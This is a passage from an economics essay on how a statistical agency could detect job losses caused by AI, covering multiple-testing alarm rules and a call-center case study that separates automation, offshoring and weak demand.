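The department could wait for several indicators to give a signal, or it could make each test stricter. The table compares these rules. The last column shows a case in which three of the 20 indicators have really changed, and each has an 80 percent chance of giving a signal at the usual 5 percent level.

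| Rule for raising an alarm | Chance of an alarm if nothing has changed (percent) | Chance of an alarm if three indicators have changed (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| At least one signal | 64 | Over 99 |
| At least two signals | 26 | 95 |
| At least three signals | 8 | 76 |
| At least four signals | 2 | 38 |
| At least one signal, with each test at 0.25 percent | 5 | 81 |

The last rule, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5 percent risk among the 20 tests, so an indicator has to change by about three standard errors instead of two. This rule causes fewer false alarms than waiting for three signals and is slightly better at detecting the real change. It suits AI displacement if the losses fall on a few groups, such as young programmers, but waiting for several signals works better if the losses are widespread.

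Both approaches require the department to decide beforehand which occupations and age groups it will test, which comparison group and version of the exposure score it will use, and how large a decline must be and how long it must last to trigger a warning. Making these choices after seeing the data makes a false alarm more likely. Analysts can still explore other groups, but they should test anything they find on later data or in another source.

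Agreement between sources is more convincing when their errors are unrelated. If two independent tests each have a 5 percent chance of wrongly showing a decline, the chance that both do so is 0.25 percent. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, it is about 1.2 percent. Two studies that use the same exposure score share its mistakes, even if one covers payrolls and the other unemployment. Payroll records and unemployment claims make a better pair, because the choice of firms can skew payroll records, while the rules on who qualifies for benefits can skew claims.

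Sources with unrelated errors can all show a decline without showing what caused it. If high interest rates have reduced hiring in exposed occupations, payrolls, postings and unemployment data should all show it. An alarm should therefore start an investigation into causes. At that stage, data that would look different under each explanation are more useful than another measure of the same decline.

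### Call centers as a test case

Call centers are an obvious place to look for displacement because chatbots can do much of the same work. Worldwide call center employment was 5.3 percent below its December 2023 peak, according to the workforce data company Revelio Labs (*After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, 2026). The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the rise of AI chatbots. Yet the Philippine industry added about 60,000 workers in 2025, according to its industry association, cited in The Straits Times (*AI was supposed to kill this industry. So why is it still growing?*, 2026).

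Both figures could be correct. The Philippine one covers a single year and includes other outsourced office work, such as bookkeeping for foreign clients. It also comes from an association with an interest in showing that the industry is healthy. If Philippine call centers grew while the global total shrank, employment elsewhere must have fallen by more than 5.3 percent.

To separate the possible causes, economists could extend the identity that Weintraub's staff used in the 1930s. Employment in country *i* is

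*Nᵢ* = *C* (1 − *a*) *sᵢ* / *p*

where *C* is the number of times customers contact companies, *a* is the share of contacts that software resolves alone, *sᵢ* is country *i*'s share of the rest, and *p* is the number of contacts each worker handles. Weak demand lowers *C*. Offshoring moves *sᵢ* from one country to another. AI can raise *a* by answering customers itself, or *p* by helping workers answer faster.

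Suppose customers make a million contacts a month, software resolves 20 percent of them, and each worker handles 800 of the rest. That requires 1,000 workers. The number falls by 5.3 percent if contacts fall by 5.3 percent, if software's share rises from 20 to 24.2 percent, or if the contacts each worker handles rise from 800 to 845. These cases look the same in employment data alone, but companies already record most of these quantities to plan shifts.

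| Measure | If AI is the cause | If offshoring is the cause | If weak demand is the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment in rich countries | Falls | Falls | Falls |
| Employment in countries that take on offshored work | Falls or grows more slowly | Rises | Falls or grows more slowly |
| Global employment | Falls | Roughly steady | Falls |
| Total customer contacts | Steady or rising | Steady | Fall |
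| Share that software resolves alone | Rises, unless AI only helps workers | Steady | Steady |

Offshoring alone doesn't explain a global decline well, because jobs lost in one country should reappear in another. It could still explain much of the loss in rich countries. A general slump is also unlikely to be the main cause, since the world economy grew in 2024 and 2025. Companies may still have cut customer service spending to save money. AI best fits the timing and the global decline, but this remains an inference without data on customer contacts.

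The causes can also overlap. Translation software could make it easier to move calls abroad, in which case AI would be causing the offshoring. If chatbots take the easy questions, the remaining calls will be longer and *p* will fall, which would hide part of the displacement. Badly designed chatbots could also raise *C*, because customers have to try again.

US payroll data do little to separate automation from offshoring. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab found that employment of customer service representatives fell noticeably in its two youngest age groups (ages 22 to 30) and grew among older workers. A company that stopped hiring in the United States would produce this pattern whether it had bought a chatbot or opened an office in Manila.

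A statistical agency could decide now what test it will use in 2027. For example, it could raise an alarm if payroll data showed employment of customer service representatives falling at least 5 percent relative to that of hotel clerks and shop assistants, and staying that low for two quarters. Those comparison jobs also depend on consumer spending but are harder to automate with a chatbot. Before raising the alarm, the agency could also require a similar fall at call center companies in the tax records. The two sources have different weaknesses, since the payroll data cover only some firms and the tax records count a bank's own call center as banking.

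A comparison group that controls for offshoring would be much harder to find. People do most of the work that a company can send abroad by phone or computer, and language models can do much of it too. The agency would have to track the work in the countries that receive it, or ask large outsourcing companies how many customer contacts they handle and how many their software resolves.
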